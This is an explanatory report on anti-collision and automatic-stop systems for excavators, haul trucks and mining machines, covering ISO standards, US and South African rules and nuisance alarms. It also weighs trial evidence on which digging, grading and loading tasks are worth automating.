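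*Deep-Learning-Based Anti-Collision System for Construction Equipment Operators* (2023) describes a camera system from South Korea that sounds an alarm when it detects a person's whole body, upper body or head. Detecting parts of the body helps when a worker is so close that the camera captures only part of them. The developers trained the software on 42,620 images from construction sites.

The developers then mounted the camera on the back of a 22-ton excavator and tested it with a man 180 cm tall, checking 1,000 consecutive video frames for each test. The system detected him in every frame when he was 1 to 11 m away, but in only 83.2 percent at 12 m. When he walked around at 4 km/h, it detected him in 98 to 99 percent of frames.

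This is a good result for one man standing or walking, but the trials do not show how well the system would detect workers kneeling beside pipes or standing half hidden in trenches. The man was also in view throughout, so the trials could not measure how often the alarm would sound when nobody was there. The false-alarm rate matters because the developers deliberately made the software more likely to give a false alarm than to miss someone.

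### What the ISO standards require

ISO 16001 covers both cameras that only show a picture and systems that detect objects and warn the operator. A detection system must respond within 300 milliseconds and give both a visible and an audible warning. It must check itself continuously, and the operator must not be able to turn off the warning with a single action.

ISO requires the alarm to be at least 3 decibels louder than the noise in the cab with the engine at its maximum governed speed. The US rule for cars requires a margin of 15 to 30 decibels. An alarm that barely meets the ISO minimum could be easy to miss, especially if the machine is noisier when digging.

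A system that meets ISO 16001 may sound an alarm whenever something is in its detection zone, even if the machine is not about to move that way. *Earth-moving machinery* (2022), the first part of the newer standard ISO 21815, covers systems that also use the machine's own movement to estimate the risk of collision. These systems can warn the operator, slow or stop the machine, or prevent it from starting to move. The standard does not cover steering away from a person.

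Under ISO 21815, the operator may be able to override the system temporarily by a deliberate action. Only an authorised person with a key, password or similar means may put it on stand-by for longer. An automatic stop that follows the standard can therefore be soft protection, but an annoyed operator cannot switch it off for the day without that authorisation.

The standard requires tests for both detection and false activations. Each test condition requires three runs, and a system that misses a person one time in ten has a 73 percent chance of passing all three. The tests take place on a hard, dry surface, without rain or snow that would affect them. They are a useful minimum, but they do not show how a machine would perform in mud or a dust cloud.

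ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2023), the part on travelling forwards and backwards, covers slowing and stopping a moving machine. The part on swinging, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2026), was published on 13 November 2026. It covers systems that warn the operator or block a swing before it starts, but not automatic braking of a swing already under way, so someone who walks into the bucket's path during a swing needs protection that this part does not specify. Both parts leave the operator responsible for safe operation.

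### Nuisance alarms

Even a technically correct alarm can be a nuisance if it sounds each time a colleague walks past at a safe distance. The operator then learns that it rarely requires action. ISO 16001 warns that operators may ignore audible warnings if too many are unwanted.

Whether operators accept alarms depends more on what causes them than on how many there are. In IronPros' *Jobsite Enforcement of Situational Awareness Saves Lives*, a John Deere marketing manager describes a customer who tried the company's detection system near a college campus. Students looking at their phones cut across the site, setting off the alarm more than 20 times in the first few hours. The customer reportedly decided never to work without the system again. This anecdote comes from the manufacturer, but it is plausible that an operator who would resent 20 alarms about a heap of soil would welcome 20 about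 real people.

In a virtual experiment, *Incorporating Worker Awareness in the Generation of Hazard Proximity Warnings* found that a system could give fewer unnecessary alarms if it took into account whether workers on foot were already aware of the hazard. Workers' awareness is a sensible basis for deciding whether to warn them but a poor one for deciding whether to stop the machine, because someone who has seen an excavator can still trip or misjudge its swing.

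*Development of a Predictive Safety Control Algorithm Using Laser Scanners for Excavators*, by Oh, Park and colleagues, describes a system that uses a laser scanner to estimate whether a worker is standing, walking, jogging or running. The software predicts the area the worker could reach, compares it with the area the excavator would sweep, and classifies the situation as safe, needing a warning or needing emergency braking. A system with a fixed zone responds the same way to a worker who is leaving as to one who is arriving, so prediction could avoid many unnecessary stops. The braking has been tested only in simulation.

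There is less evidence on how operators respond than on how well sensors detect people. In *Warning Methods for the Excavator Operation*, Miyata, Hane and colleagues (2005) had ten professional operators try a system with two adjustable zones: the area where the machine could hit someone, and a larger area where workers felt in danger. A trial that small can show whether the idea works in practice, but not whether it prevents accidents.

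### An excavator that slows at 6 m and stops at 4 m

Develon's E-Stop, an option on its latest crawler excavators, combines warnings with automatic action. According to KHL, software detects people in images from six cameras that cover all sides of the machine, and three radar sensors measure distance over 330 degrees. When a person is within 6 m, the excavator slows down and warnings sound inside and outside the cab. At 4 m, the system stops swing and reverse movements. If the obstacle is a tree, a large stone or another machine, the system only alerts the operator.

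A worker walking towards the excavator at 4 km/h takes 1.8 seconds to get from 6 m to 4 m away, which is long enough to hear the outside alarm and stop. If the machine is also reversing towards the worker at 3 km/h, the worker has about one second. The outer zone is useful even if the operator does nothing, because it warns the worker and makes the machine easier to stop.

According to Construction Equipment's *AI, Cameras, and E-Stops*, which describes Develon's system for American readers, the system typically stops the machine at 6.5 feet (2 m), and users can adjust the sensitivity. If the body of the machine sweeps a circle 3 m in radius and the zone starts at its edge, a 4 m zone covers two and a half times as much ground as a 2 m zone. The smaller zone will cause far fewer stops but leave much less room for error. A site manager should choose the setting, because an operator who is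 behind schedule has a reason to choose the smallest zone.

Neither zone covers everything the excavator can hit. A worker 7 m from the body is outside both zones but may be within reach of the bucket. This gap is less serious than a blind area behind the engine because the operator can usually see the bucket. However, an operator watching the trench may not see someone approaching from the side.

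The system is usable because it stops only for people. An excavator loading a truck has to swing its bucket over the truck, so a system that stopped for every large object would make the job impossible. The cost rule also supports the distinction, because C, the cost of a collision, is small for a heap of soil and very large for a person. Develon similarly argues that if the machine kept stopping for harmless objects, operators would lose confidence in it and look for ways around it.

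The machine stops automatically only if its software recognises a person. If the software mistakes a crouching worker for a stone, the operator gets an alert but the machine keeps moving. Reflective strips, which site workers commonly wear, made automatic braking worse in two of the three cars in the American night tests. Software trained on construction workers may handle the strips better, but buyers should ask for test results with people in work clothes, in the dark and in awkward positions.

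Develon reports that an operator in its French trials stopped thinking about the system after a week because it did not disturb the work. The operator also said that the machine was "watching" and would help if necessary. This suggests that nuisance stops were not a problem, but also that operators may rely on the system too much. They see it work often, and if they trust it, they can skip looking over their shoulder. In both respects it resembles adaptive cruise control more than a car's emergency brake.

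### The US rule for continuous mining machines

A continuous mining machine cuts coal with a rotating drum and passes it back along a conveyor, often to shuttle cars. Many operators walk beside the machine with a remote control, in a dark, narrow tunnel with a slippery floor. The US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) reviewed accidents from 1984 to 2013 and found 75 deaths in underground coal mines that proximity detection could have prevented, 34 of them involving continuous mining machines.

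MSHA's *Proximity Detection Systems for Continuous Mining Machines in Underground Coal Mines* (2015) requires these machines to warn miners by sound and light, then stop automatically before touching anyone. The final deadline for compliance was March 2018. All four systems approved at the time relied on a tag worn by the miner, so the rule requires mine operators to provide one for everyone in the working area. The machine must stay still while anyone is inside the stop zone, so this is much closer to hard protection than an excavator's stop that the operator can override.

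MSHA first proposed a fixed stopping distance of 3 feet (0.9 m). Mining companies and others objected that the tag signals were too imprecise and conditions too varied for one distance to work everywhere. The final rule lets each mine set the distance, provided that the machine stops in time. This is sensible, because a distance that works on a level, dry floor may be too short on a steep or slippery one.

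Under the rule, the system has to stop only the hazardous movements, which are driving and swinging the conveyor, and can leave the rest of the machine running. NIOSH recommended allowing systems that locate each miner and block only the movements that could hit them. Such systems would reduce nuisance stops and let operators stand where they are safest.

MSHA made an exception for cutting, requiring automatic stopping only while the machine is moving between places or repositioning, because all 34 deaths had happened during those movements. Automatic stopping could also endanger the operator during cutting. They may have to stand close to the machine while it cuts coal, and a system that forced them back could push them into the path of a shuttle car.

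Tags also cause problems. For example, the dust monitor that some miners wear can interfere with the tag unless the two are at least 15 cm apart. Some commenters on the rule argued that no system was reliable enough underground, but MSHA replied that its own tests showed the four approved systems worked.

Nuisance stops are hard to tolerate when accidents are rare. About 860 machines were in use in 2015. If that number was typical of the whole 30 years, the 34 deaths amount to about one for every 760 years of machine operation. If each machine stopped for a person once a shift, with two shifts a day and 250 working days a year, there would be about 380,000 stops for each death. Operators will almost never see the system save a life, so they will judge it by how much it interrupts them.

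In 2015, MSHA proposed extending the requirement to coal-hauling machines and scoops. Results from mines that had already fitted such systems were mixed. For *Mineworkers' Perceptions of Mobile Proximity Detection Systems*, Bellanca, Swanson and colleagues interviewed workers at seven of these mines. The workers said the systems affected loading, driving, maintenance and setting up work areas, and described more work, exposure and risk. Interviews cannot show whether accidents increased, but they are good evidence that a system suited to one machine may not suit another. People near haulage vehicles still need some protection, since the paper also reports 42 deaths and 179 non-fatal accidents between 1984 and 2014 in which these vehicles pinned, crushed or struck someone.

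### South Africa's rule and the mining industry's scale

South Africa requires automatic action on a wider range of machines. Its rules, reproduced in *Mine Health And Safety Regulations* (Le Roux, 2023), cover diesel vehicles that do not run on rails. An underground vehicle must detect nearby pedestrians and warn both them and the driver. If nobody acts to prevent a collision, the vehicle must slow to a safe speed and then brake automatically. Similar requirements apply when two vehicles approach each other, including above ground. If the system fails, it must go into a safe state without human help.

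The automatic part took effect on 21 December 2022, the day the government published the notice, with no transition period. Lawyers quoted in Engineering News' *TMM anti-collision system regulations may have implications for mining equipment OEMs* expected automatic systems to take substantially more time and money to find and test than systems that only detect and warn. An abrupt deadline can lead mines to buy equipment before they know whether it works in their tunnels. In *Release of 2024 mine health and safety statistics*, mining minister Mantashe was still urging the industry to adopt collision avoidance.

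The mining industry describes such equipment on a scale of controls, whose numbers have nothing to do with Sheridan's levels of automation. Creamer Media's *Driving mining safety to new heights* attributes the level 9 criteria to EMESRT, an industry group. Levels 3 to 6 in slides by Lourens (2023), from the supplier Booyco Electronics, deal with matters such as operating procedures and fatigue. The top three concern collisions more directly:

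| Level | Type of control | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Operator awareness | Alerts the operator |
| 8 | Advisory | Tells the operator to slow down or stop |
| 9 | Intervention | Slows or stops the vehicle |

Levels 7 and 8 both support the operator with warnings. An instruction to stop may still be better than a general alert, as with the clearer alarm for aborted take-offs. The South African rule requires level 9.

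### Effects on accidents

The clearest figures on the benefits are forecasts. MSHA (2015) projected that its rule would prevent 9 deaths and 49 injuries over ten years. The projection is based on judgments about which past accidents a working system could have prevented, so it doesn't account for tags that stop working, badly chosen zones or any new risks the system creates.

The US rule should have been fairly easy to evaluate. At the earlier rate of 1.1 deaths a year, the chance of three years passing without a death is only about 3 percent. But a lower death count would be convincing only if it were adjusted for changes in the number of machines and hours worked. The NIOSH paper *Developing effective proximity detection systems for underground coal mines* says that the effectiveness of proximity detection had yet to be fully studied or validated for vehicles other than continuous mining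 machines.

South Africa's figures do not settle the question either. The vehicles covered by the rule were involved in 16 deaths in 2021 and 17 in 2022, according to Mining Weekly's *Trackless mobile machinery one of mining’s burning issues, ENSafrica webinar hears*. Creamer (2026) reports in *Worrying fall-of-ground regression outlined by Minerals Council at Mining Indaba* that deaths of all kinds in the country's mines fell to a record low of 41 in 2025, one fewer than in 2024. That total includes 15 deaths from rockfalls, so it is a poor measure of collision deaths. The case for automatic stopping on these machines therefore rests mainly on reaction times and on how past accidents happened. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for automatic braking in cars, where researchers have compared millions of vehicles.

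### When stopping is safe

Stopping is usually safe when a machine is moving slowly on level ground, carries no hanging load and has nothing close behind it. An excavator often meets these conditions when it is reversing or starting a swing with an empty bucket. A false stop then delays work by a few seconds, so the system can act on fairly weak evidence.

A mining machine can respond more strictly than a car when its safety system fails. A car whose sensor is covered in snow can do little more than show a warning light, because stopping on a motorway would be dangerous. The US mining rule requires the system to keep the machine from moving if any part of the system mounted on the machine is not working properly, except to get the machine out of an unsafe place for repair.

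A suspended load makes a sudden stop more dangerous. If an excavator is carrying a pipe on a 4 m sling at 2 m/s and the boom stops at once, the pipe swings on about 1.3 m, possibly into the worker who triggered the stop. At 1 m/s it swings on about 0.6 m. The system should slow the boom early and stop it gradually. Workers who guide the pipe also have to stand near it, so an automatic stop triggered by anyone within 4 m would prevent them from doing the job. For lifting, a low speed limit and a warning may be better, with an automatic stop only for people outside the lifting crew.

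A machine may be unable to stop on a slippery slope. On level ground with a friction coefficient of 0.3, a truck travelling at 30 km/h needs about 12 m to stop once it is braking. On a 10 percent downhill ramp it needs 18 m. If mud or ice lowers the coefficient to 0.1, the truck will not stop on that ramp however hard it brakes. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2026) describes an empty haul truck that slid about 60 m down a ramp, and a driverless one that slid, spun round and hit another. It is unclear from the summary whether automatic braking played a part, but the incidents show the conditions a collision system has to handle. On such a ramp, the system has to limit speed before the descent because emergency braking may only make the truck slide.

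A haul truck that brakes by itself can be hit from behind, much as a lorry can on the road. South Africa's sequence of warning, slowing and then braking gives the driver behind more time to react than an immediate full stop would. The requirement for vehicles to detect each other also helps, because the truck behind should slow down by itself too.

A stopped machine may need to move again to free someone it has pinned against a wall. A system that blocks all movement while a person is nearby could delay the rescue, so the operator needs a deliberate, temporary override, preferably one that allows only slow movement away from the person.

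## Which digging, grading and loading tasks are worth automating

Excavators and dozers can automate the work itself, not just the stop that protects people nearby, so the choice between informing the operator and acting for them affects speed, accuracy and fuel use as well as safety. In most trials, a display that shows where to dig saves time at every skill level. Adding automatic control of the bucket or blade helps novices a great deal more, but seems to save experts only about another tenth of the time.

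### From a display to an empty cab

Japanese researchers sorted the possibilities into levels in Morikawa and Otsuki (2020), in *Study on the level concept of autonomous construction in mechanized construction*. Simplified, their scale has four steps above fully manual work:

| Help | What the machine does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Shows how far the cutting edge is from the planned surface | Operate every control |
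| Blade or bucket control | Holds the cutting edge to the planned surface | Choose where to dig and operate the other controls |
| Automatic cycle | Digs, moves and dumps repeatedly | Watch, and take over if conditions change |
| Unmanned work | Does the job with nobody in the cab | Set the plan and deal with problems |

The display only informs the operator, while the other three act. Blade or bucket control works continuously, so it is more like lane centring in a car than emergency braking.

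On an excavator, satellite receivers locate the body. Tilt sensors measure the angles of the boom (the arm attached to the body), the stick (the second arm) and the bucket. If these three parts have lengths L₁, L₂ and L₃ and make angles θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ with the horizontal, the height of the cutting edge is

z = z₀ + L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin θ₂ + L₃ sin θ₃

where z₀ is the height of the boom's pivot. The computer compares z with the design and either shows the operator the difference or adjusts the hydraulic valves to remove it.

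The formula also shows why a flat trench floor is hard to dig by hand. A 3 m stick that swings from 30 degrees before vertical to vertical lowers its end by 40 cm, then raises it again as it swings past vertical. To keep the floor level within 3 cm, the operator has to move the boom the opposite way at the right speed while also turning the bucket. With bucket control, the operator moves only the stick, and the system moves the boom and bucket.

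None of these sensors needs light, so the system works in darkness, in dust, and when the edge of the trench hides the bucket. But like the satellite-guided display for snowploughs, it contains only the plan, so it does not show stones or unmapped pipes.

Bucket control is older than the displays. Morikawa and Otsuki write that manufacturers sold semi-automatic excavators around 1990, but a recession brought many workers back to construction and few companies bought the machines. A machine that lets a novice dig like an expert is worth much less when companies can easily hire experts.

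Automation also gives the operator new tasks. *How is the Profession of Excavator Operator Changing?* (Starke, Waurich and colleagues, 2024) compares four ways of digging a trench. With a paper plan, the operator marks out the line and checks the depth with surveying tools. With a display, the operator first touches the ground with the bucket to set a reference height. For an automated trench, the operator loads a 3D model, checks satellite reception and estimates soil properties.

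Someone also has to check that the model matches what the client wants built, because the system will follow a wrong model and dig the trench in the wrong place. Even a 0.2-degree calibration error in the boom sensor makes the calculated height of a bucket 8 m away wrong by almost 3 cm.

### Do novices gain more than experts?

Trimble, which makes these systems, had 16 operators in Ohio dig the same trench three times, first without help, then with a display, and then with bucket control. The trench was 15 m long, 1 m wide and 0.5 m deep, with a tolerance of 3 cm. The table uses results from HeavyQuip Magazine's *Trimble Proves How Much Automatic Guidance Improves Operators Perform* (2021); the last column is calculated from the other two.

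| Operators | Time saved with a display | Time saved with bucket control | Extra saving from control, compared with the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Almost 50% | 62% | About 24% |
| Intermediate | 27% | 38% | 15% |
| Experts | 39% | 45% | 10% |

Novices took about 25 minutes without help and 8 minutes 25 seconds with bucket control, according to Construction Equipment's *Trimble studies show machine tech results*. With bucket control, they were faster than unaided experts, who took 9 minutes 56 seconds. Everyone met the tolerance each time, so the gain was in speed.

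Every operator used the methods in the same order, so some of the improvement probably came from practice, especially among novices. Trimble also had an interest in the result. An independent trial by Japan's Public Works Research Institute is therefore valuable, although it used a different machine. *Comparative Study of Experienced and Inexperienced Operators with Auto-controlled Construction Machine* (Hashimoto and Fujino, 2019) describes the trial, in which ten people levelled a 65 m strip of road base with a motor grader, with and without automatic blade control. Four had at least 15 years of experience and six had less than ten.

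| | Experienced: manual | Experienced: blade control | Less experienced: manual | Less experienced: blade control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average grading time | 57 min | 51 min | 102 min | 64 min |
| Spread of height errors (standard deviation) | 13 mm | 10 mm | 28 mm | 14 mm |

Automatic blade control cut the less experienced operators' time by 37 percent and halved the spread of their errors. It cut the experienced operators' time by about 10 percent. Hashimoto and Fujino suggest that the system could make inexperienced operators as efficient as experienced ones, but inexperienced operators using it still took 13 percent longer than experienced operators working by hand.

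Experts saved 45 percent of their time in the Ohio trial but only 10 percent in the Japanese one. Much of the difference may come from time spent checking heights. In Ohio, operators without help had to ask someone to measure the trench, which the display made unnecessary. The Japanese times leave out measurement. Experts in Ohio also saved about 10 percent when using bucket control compared with using the display. Experts may therefore benefit mainly from knowing the depth, while novices also need help moving the bucket.

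In a smaller test on a Danish road project, however, the expert saved more time than the less skilled operator. Each shaped a slope with and without Trimble's bucket control. With it, the expert's time fell from 37 to 22 minutes and the other operator's from 43 to 31, which Trimble reports as 41 and 28 percent faster. Both became much more accurate, but about a quarter of the measured points were still outside the 3 cm tolerance. The test had only one operator at each skill level, so it is weak evidence about experts in general.

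Displays can also change how someone digs. *The Influence of Real-Time Feedback on Excavator Operator Actions in Footing Excavation* (2025) reports a Korean experiment in which one operator dug four foundation pits with a display and four with a colleague measuring depths. The display cut the total time from 3,650 to 2,652 seconds, or 27 percent. The operator needed 57 digging cycles instead of 68, and each cycle took about 47 seconds instead of 54, so fewer cycles and faster cycles each accounted for roughly half of the time saved. The display also made the work safer because the colleague no longer had to stand beside the pit.

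Park, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparative Analysis of Automated Machine Guidance and Control Systems*, found that guidance and control systems raised trenching productivity by 81 percent. At that rate, the same trench takes 45 percent less time, which is close to Trimble's result for experts, so a higher percentage does not always mean a larger saving.

### Fuel

The evidence on fuel comes mostly from manufacturers. Caterpillar (2015) describes a 2006 study in which the same operators built two similar roads, one with conventional methods and one with its AccuGrade system. The AccuGrade road took one and a half days instead of three and a half and used 43 percent less fuel. Caterpillar acknowledged that customers usually reported smaller gains.

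Time fell by 57 percent in that study, more than fuel use did, possibly because much of the time saved had been spent waiting for measurements with the engine idling, which burns little fuel. A company that estimates fuel savings from time savings may overestimate them.

More recent claims are lower. Caterpillar's *Use Cat® Grade with Assist for Efficiency* advertises fuel savings of up to 25 percent with bucket control, and Hitachi Construction Machinery's *ICT Construction* mentions excavator trials in which displays cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 24 percent. The two companies did not test their systems on the same job, so these figures do not show that automatic control saves more fuel than a display.

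### Machines that dig by themselves

In 2020, Morikawa and Otsuki classed excavators that complete a digging job by themselves as being at the research stage. By August 2026, such excavators were working on customers' sites. Bedrock Robotics (2026) announced that its excavators were digging with no operator on three US projects, including a water treatment plant in Nevada. A site manager sets the plan, and the machine stops if a person comes too close. The company had tested the machines under human supervision for a year. It began paid autonomous work in mid-August, according to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026).

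The announcement shows that unmanned digging is commercially possible, but gives no output per hour to compare with a human's. A small-scale experiment does. In *From Target Selection to Digging* (2026), an excavator completed three runs of five scoops each without human help:

| | Average scoop | Average time per scoop | Material moved per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous system | 6.3 kg | 42 s | 9.0 kg |
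| Professional operator | 7.0 kg | 32 s | 13.0 kg |
| Developer, by remote control | 5.2 kg | 45 s | 6.9 kg |

The system moved about 69 percent as much material per minute as the professional and 31 percent more than the developer. Its times include starting up and finishing, which may make the comparison with the professional a little unfair. At that rate it would need 11.6 hours to match eight hours of professional work, so it could still be useful if it can run longer each day.

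Digging is harder to automate in difficult ground. *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (2025) reports 40 attempts to dig out rocks 0.4 or 0.7 m across. The autonomous excavator succeeded 70 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for a person with about 300 hours of experience. With small rocks, both succeeded 90 percent of the time in soft soil, but in hard soil the machine's success rate fell to 50 percent and the person's to 80 percent.

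Forty attempts are too few to measure these gaps precisely, but the reasons for failure are informative. The machine had trouble when a rock disappeared behind the bucket or debris built up around it. The person remembered where the hidden rock was, and when debris built up, moved the bucket and tried a cleaner approach. The human operator was not an expert, so a veteran might have done better.

Machines that repeat simpler movements have had clearer success. In Austin, Texas, a driverless roller compacted soil at an airport extension for 30 days. The contractor reported that daily downtime fell from six hours to less than one, according to Fast Company's *This drum roller doesn't need a driver*. The benefit came from less downtime rather than faster rolling. *Caterpillar Previews 5 Autonomous Equipment Lines at CES* (Waldschmidt, 2026) reports that driverless 100-ton trucks at a quarry in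 Virginia have hauled more than 2 million tons in a little over a year, which is about 20,000 full loads.

### Automated trenching and the operator's job

*Artificial intelligence-based vehicular automation fitted to excavators to automate trenching*, a 2023 study by the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work, describes how the job changes when an American start-up converts ordinary excavators into trenching robots. Customers use the robots on solar and wind farms, where digging long trenches across open land is repetitive.

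The operator decides where the trench goes and how deep it is. They draw a digital boundary that the excavator may not cross, set up emergency stops around the site and start the machine. It then digs by itself, using satellite positioning, cameras and motion sensors. The operator can supervise from the cab or elsewhere, and can take over at any time. If the cameras detect a person in the safety zone, the machine pauses.

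An automated excavator can work without breaks, though it is not necessarily faster than a trained operator. The operator can meanwhile do other work, such as installing supports to stop the trench walls from collapsing. Working outside the cab also reduces exposure to vibration, which can cause back pain and other health problems. But an operator installing supports is on foot near a trench and a moving excavator, so the overall effect on safety depends on what the operator does instead of driving.

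Supervision can also be tiring. EU-OSHA notes that extra screens and alerts may add to the operator's mental workload, though any increase is hard to measure and depends on whether the operator works in the cab or remotely.

The start-up trains operators for two to three weeks and considers this a gain in skill. It sees no concrete risk that operators will lose their old skills, because customers still use manual mode for complicated jobs. In a city, for example, a skilled operator can feel the resistance of a water pipe that the machine has not detected.

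The argument for automating simple, open trenches works for operators who already know how to dig, but it is less convincing for beginners, who would otherwise practise on them. *Intuitive interaction flow* (2024), a study of how excavator operators and machines can share tasks, cites earlier research that it takes five to ten years to become an expert. If machines do most of the easy trenches, companies may need to set aside some manual digging for trainees, even though it is slower.

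The study's main weakness is that its evidence comes from interviews at the company that makes the system. The interviewees reported no accidents and said that customers' initial mistrust disappears with experience. They may be right, but contractors and operators who had stopped using the machine might have given a different account.

Hashimoto and Fujino collected a little direct evidence on attention by tracking the eyes of some of their grader operators. With manual control, two less experienced operators looked at the area near the blade 90 percent of the time. With blade control, this fell to 51 percent for one and 70 percent for the other. Both looked ahead more, which should help them notice people and obstacles, but they also spent more time looking elsewhere, including at monitors. The trial was too short to show whether they would keep watching their surroundings after months with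 the system, or how well they would grade if it failed.

### What operators would hand over

Contractors interviewed for Hitachi Construction Machinery's *Is progression to fully automated excavators possible?* agreed that excavators would still need operators. They were more willing to automate haul trucks and welcomed semi-automatic functions. Their views fit the evidence from quarries and the boulder trials, although a few contractors chosen by a manufacturer cannot represent the whole industry.

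Experienced workers may resist even a display. Starke and colleagues, drawing on interviews and workshops with instructors, say that older employees in particular may not use digital systems because they have managed well without them. That reluctance is understandable for automatic control if it benefits experts by only about 10 percent, but it makes less sense for displays, which saved experts 39 percent in the Ohio trial.

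Operators also have reasons other than speed to resist automation. In a 2019 poll by the machine manufacturer Volvo CE, three in five machine operators thought that computer technology could make their job completely redundant. The trials suggest a less drastic threat that could arrive sooner. If bucket control lets a novice dig a simple trench as fast as an unaided expert, the expert may lose bargaining power even if every cab still has an operator.

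*Design of a Database-Driven Assist Control for a Hydraulic Excavator* (Hiraoka, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) links high productivity to operators' sense of accomplishment and motivation to work. An assistant that helps operators dig well might preserve that satisfaction better than one that leaves them watching a screen.

Operators are most reluctant to give up human help near buried pipes and cables. *Investigating the Cognition-Control Pattern of Multi-Worker Human-Robot Collaboration in Construction*, by Liu and Ham, reports a survey of 104 excavator operators. More than 85 percent agreed that digging always requires a spotter, a colleague who watches the work and gives directions.

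### Choosing the task

A task is easier to automate if the machine repeats the same movement. A roller makes similar passes all day, so its developers can test most of what it will do. An excavator loading trucks also repeats a cycle, but its developers have to handle far more variation because each scoop changes the pile and each truck may stop in a slightly different place.

A task is easier to automate when its target can be measured. A computer can check whether a trench is 50 cm deep, but not so easily whether an operator would consider the ground firm enough for a foundation. This is why automatic control was used early on to finish surfaces, even though that work demands great precision.

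The third advantage is that the machine can usually stop safely. A car on a motorway may give its driver a second to take over, but an excavator digging an open trench can usually stop and wait ten minutes for help. Its supervisor therefore doesn't have to watch as closely as the driver of a partially automated car. But stopping works only if the machine recognises the problem in time, and it may not detect a gas pipe until the bucket has damaged it.

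The risk of striking buried services is the strongest reason for caution about automating digging. Liu and Ham estimate that the US has 400,000 to 800,000 strikes a year, costing $50 billion to $100 billion, which works out at about $125,000 each. If automation saves $200 on a trench, one extra strike in every 625 trenches would cancel the saving. Reliable maps would help, but Liu and Ham report that more than 70 percent of strikes happen despite the use of the existing system for locating buried lines.

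Manual digging is hardly a safe alternative by itself. When Liu and Ham had 20 people operate a virtual excavator with a spotter's help, the operators averaged 0.25 collisions at a quiet roadside site and 3.4 in a noisy city centre. Traffic noise would not distract an automatic system, so such a system could do better where the location of the pipes is certain. Power Progress' *Gravis Robotics brings Physical AI to construction* (2026) describes a system that shows buried services on a tablet and can dig a trench by itself. Digital limits can also keep the boom away from overhead power lines, whose position is much easier to check.

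People nearby also interrupt the work. Suppose an automated machine saves ten minutes on an hour's digging but pauses for one minute each time someone enters its safety zone. Ten interruptions an hour would cancel the saving. That many are unlikely on a solar farm, but a pipe-laying crew could easily cause them.

The table applies these considerations to common tasks. The recommendations are judgements based on the trials and field reports.

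| Task | Favours automation | Counts against it | Suitable help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compacting soil on a closed site | Repeated passes, easy to stop | People entering the area | Unmanned work |
| Hauling on a fixed quarry route | Repeated route | Slippery ramps, other vehicles | Unmanned work |
| Long trenches on open land | Known line and depth, few people | Unexpected stones or pipes | Unmanned work with remote supervision |
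| Final grading | Precise, measurable surface | Kerbs and other obstacles | Blade or bucket control |
| Loading trucks from a loose pile | Repeated cycle | Changing pile, trucks in different positions | Automatic cycle with a supervisor |
| Removing boulders from hard soil | Little | Hidden shape and resistance | Manual work |
| Trenching in a city street | Known line and depth | Buried services, passers-by | Display, manual digging and a spotter |

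One job can include several of these tasks. If a 100 m trench crosses two mapped pipes and the operator digs by hand for 2 m on either side of each, the machine can dig the other 92 m. It needs to stop well before each crossing and wait for the operator, who should also be able to widen the manual stretch if the map looks doubtful.
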